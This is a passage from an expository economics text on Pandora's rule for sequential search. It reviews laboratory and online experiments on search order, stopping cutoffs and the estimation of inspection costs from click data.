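An earlier experiment tests the index order more sharply. In *Costly Information Acquisition*, Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues (2006) gave 129 students ten games with three projects each: a sure dollar, a long shot and a likely winner. For a dollar each, students could find out whether the long shot and the likely winner would pay. In one game, the long shot paid $21 with probability 0.09 and the likely winner $10 with probability 0.76. Their indices are 9.89 and 8.68, so the long shot should be checked first.

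Gabaix and colleagues compared Weitzman's rule with a simpler one that treats each inspection as the last. In this game, inspecting only the long shot gains 0.80 on average after the inspection cost, and inspecting only the likely winner gains 5.84, so the simpler rule starts with the likely winner. The two rules prescribed different choices in five of the games.

| | First moves that follow the index | First moves that follow the simpler rule | Loss from opening the wrong project first |
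|---|---|---|---|
| Five games where the rules disagree | 34% | 63% | 2 to 10 cents |
| Five games where they agree | 74% | 74% | 34 to 64 cents |

The losses in the last column can be calculated from the odds and prizes. When the rules disagree, a wrong start loses the difference between the two indices multiplied by both chances of success. The long shot's chance was about one in ten, so the loss was at most 1.4 per cent of what the game was worth. Where the rules agreed, a wrong start lost between 3 and 11 per cent, and subjects made that mistake much less often. Nearly half of the subjects never followed the index rule all the way through in any of the five games where it differed from the simpler one. But because 8 cents was at stake, we can't tell from the experiment whether they would also have ignored a large gain.

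The simpler rule explains the Cypriot results less well than Pandora's rule does. Someone who looked only one inspection ahead would have switched to the safe box at X = 50, while someone following Pandora's rule would have switched at 60. The subjects' choices changed most sharply at 67. A referee suggested to Gabaix and colleagues that people might try the long shot first, contrary to the simpler rule, if it offered a $70 prize with probability 0.1.

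In many ordinary searches, the shortcut and the rule give the same order. Under the bell-curve formula that Ursu and colleagues use, a traveller who clicks the most promising hotel first is following the rule if every hotel in the list is equally uncertain and equally costly to check. The shortcut can give the wrong order only when the options differ in uncertainty or in the cost of checking them.

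### Stopping too early, and moving the cutoff

When all the boxes look alike beforehand, only the cutoff matters. Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, tested this by writing sums of money as three or seven additions and subtractions, so that valuing an option took effort. Students chose from 10, 20 or 40 such options and were paid the value of their choice in two random rounds.

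The students missed the best option in 38 per cent of rounds and got 17 per cent less than it was worth. With forty long sums, they missed it 65 per cent of the time. A perfect searcher who disliked arithmetic would also stop before finding the best option, and nobody can observe how much the students disliked it, so these losses do not measure how badly they searched.

To study when people stop searching, Caplin and colleagues let 76 other students change their selection whenever they liked and paid them for whatever they had selected at a random moment. This gave the students a reason to select the best option they had found so far. A fixed cutoff for each setting accounted for about 86 per cent of their decisions to stop or continue with the short sums and 78 per cent with the long ones, while guessing would account for 50 per cent.

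The cutoffs were lower for long sums, as they should be when inspection takes more effort. But they also rose with the number of options, from $9.54 for ten short sums to $15.54 for forty, though in theory the number of options should make no difference. The students also failed to lower their cutoffs as a round went on, although further effort was becoming less likely to affect their pay. Caplin and colleagues conclude that people may be using a rule of thumb that works reasonably well, without adjusting it to each situation.

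About half of the students worked down the screen from the top, which is harmless when every option has the same odds and takes the same effort to check. When short and long sums appeared together, 11 of 21 subjects tended to start with the short ones. The rule prescribes this order because short sums take less effort to check.

Searchers who don't know the odds should revise their cutoffs as they learn. Casner (2020), in *Learning while shopping*, found that cutoffs fell during such searches, but many subjects began with a higher cutoff than the theory recommends, apparently to learn about the market before settling on a standard. Casner suggests that people search too little in experiments partly because nobody tells them what they missed by stopping.

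Some people move their cutoff price the wrong way. *The Consumer's Reservation Price as an Adaptive Aspiration Level* reports an online experiment in which subjects who gave up without buying had often become more demanding after seeing a lower price. When they found a price one euro lower, the highest price they would accept fell by more than two euros. A buyer who does this can end up never accepting a good offer.

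In *Evaluating Search Cost Models* (Düll, Karle and colleagues, 2025), online workers looked for the lowest price among up to 100 shops and had to type a 16-digit code to see each price. Many stopped after one or two shops, while a substantial share visited more than ten. Many also went back to a shop they had passed over. If shops are identical and each visit takes the same effort, nobody should go back before visiting all 100, because a price good enough to accept later was good enough to accept at once. Fatigue could explain going back, by making each further visit harder, and so could learning. When shops differ, going back is not evidence against the rule, under which the company sometimes returns to partner C after checking A.

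### Inferring search costs from clicks

Online shops record which products a visitor opened and bought, and some also record the order. Researchers use these records to estimate preferences and inspection costs by assuming that shoppers follow the rule. Under that assumption, the products a shopper opened had higher indices than those she left closed, and each decision to go on or stop shows whether her best find so far was below the next index. *Pre-Training Estimators for Structural Models* (2025) points out that phone location data could allow the same kind of estimation for visits to physical shops.

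Suppose a shopper faces many hotels whose value to her has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. She keeps looking after finding one worth 6.0 and stops after finding one worth 6.8. Her cutoff must lie between those values, so by the bell-curve formula her inspection cost is between 0.2 and 0.4. The researcher does not see what each hotel is worth to her, but can use records from many shoppers to estimate it from prices, ratings and other features, allowing for personal taste.

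The method usually relies on Weitzman's own strong assumptions, which *An MPEC Estimator for the Sequential Search Model* (2024) lists as known odds, independent values and inspections that reveal everything. The hotel model in *Estimating Parameters of Structural Models Using Neural Networks* (2025) also lets the inspection cost depend on a hotel's position in the list. It treats the first click as free because some data sets include only people who clicked at least once.

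The estimated cost depends heavily on how much a click is assumed to reveal. If opening a hotel's page tells the shopper only half as much, so that her estimate after the click has a standard deviation of 1 instead of 2, the same behaviour implies a cost between 0.014 and 0.083, and the researcher would have overestimated her cost by a factor of about 5 to 14.

Even when an experiment controls the odds, estimates of search costs can reflect something other than effort. In *Search Costs and Context Effects*, Karle, Kerzenmacher and colleagues (2024) raised the prices in an online experiment while keeping the work per price quotation the same, and the standard estimate of the search cost rose too. People seem to care less about saving a given sum when prices are high. Once the model allowed for this, the estimated costs no longer depended on the price level and roughly matched the value of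 the subjects' time.

Düll and colleagues asked whether estimates like these can still predict behaviour when the assumptions are false. They estimated search costs under the sequential model and under a rival model where shoppers decide at the start how many shops to visit. The two models predicted the number of visits and the prices paid about equally well, although the experiment let people decide after every visit. Telling subjects the distribution of prices made little difference to accuracy. Apparently, a model with an estimated range of costs can predict well even when shoppers depart from the rule in many ways, so its accuracy is poor evidence that they follow it. According to Düll and colleagues' review, direct comparisons of the two models in real markets give mixed results. Records of online book buyers and of car insurance customers fit the fixed-number model better, while another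 study found that people tend to buy a product they discovered late, which fits sequential search.

### Which searches could refute the rule?

If a researcher knows the odds and the inspection costs but not how much each inspection reveals, very few patterns of search contradict the rule. *Feasible Search Behavior* identifies exactly which patterns do, for boxes with two possible payoffs.

Suppose a company can choose among three suppliers like partner B, each worth 12 with probability one quarter and otherwise nothing. Inspecting a supplier costs 1, and the company has no fallback. If inspection reveals everything, the company checks a second supplier 75 per cent of the time and a third 56 per cent of the time, or 2.31 suppliers on average.

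Suppose that a check is less informative. It has a one-in-ten chance of showing that the supplier is worth 12, and otherwise it leaves the supplier worth 2 on average. Each supplier's index is then 12 − 1/0.1 = 2. After a disappointing check, the company has an option worth 2, and the next supplier's index is also 2. It could therefore stop after one check or continue, in any order, until it found a supplier worth 12 or ran out of suppliers, which would take 2.71 checks on average.

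The paper proves that if any kind of inspection can make a search pattern consistent with the rule, this kind can. The researcher can reject the rule only if the company averages more than 2.71 checks, or more than 1.9 checks across the two suppliers it visits most. This kind of inspection is also the worst for the company. The company's search is worth 2, the same as if checks revealed nothing, compared with 4.6 if they revealed everything.

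The same uncertainty affects cost estimates. If 90 per cent of companies went on to a second supplier and 81 per cent to a third, their inspection cost could be anything up to 1. Data on how often people inspect each option therefore set an upper limit on the cost but no lower limit above zero. Records of purchases do not remove the problem. When every option has the same expected payoff less cost, one kind of inspection can again account for every combination of searches and purchases that any kind could.

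The order of search can still show that people break the rule when the options differ enough. Partner B's index is at most 8 whatever a check reveals, so a company would break the rule if it checked B before a supplier whose expected payoff less cost was 9. But the researcher has to know the costs to test this. If each product could have its own unknown cost, the researcher could explain any order by assigning lower costs to the products opened earlier. Studies that use click data avoid this problem only by restricting the costs, for example by assuming that they depend on a product's place in the list.

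A laboratory test is much harder to explain away, because the experimenter fixes the cost and opening a box reveals everything in it. How subjects perceive the odds remains uncertain. In Gabaix and colleagues' game with the $21 prize, someone who mistook the 9 per cent chance for 8 per cent would be right to open the likely winner first, since the long shot's index would fall from 9.89 to 8.5. But studies usually find that people give small chances too much weight, and that error would have led them to open the long shot first.
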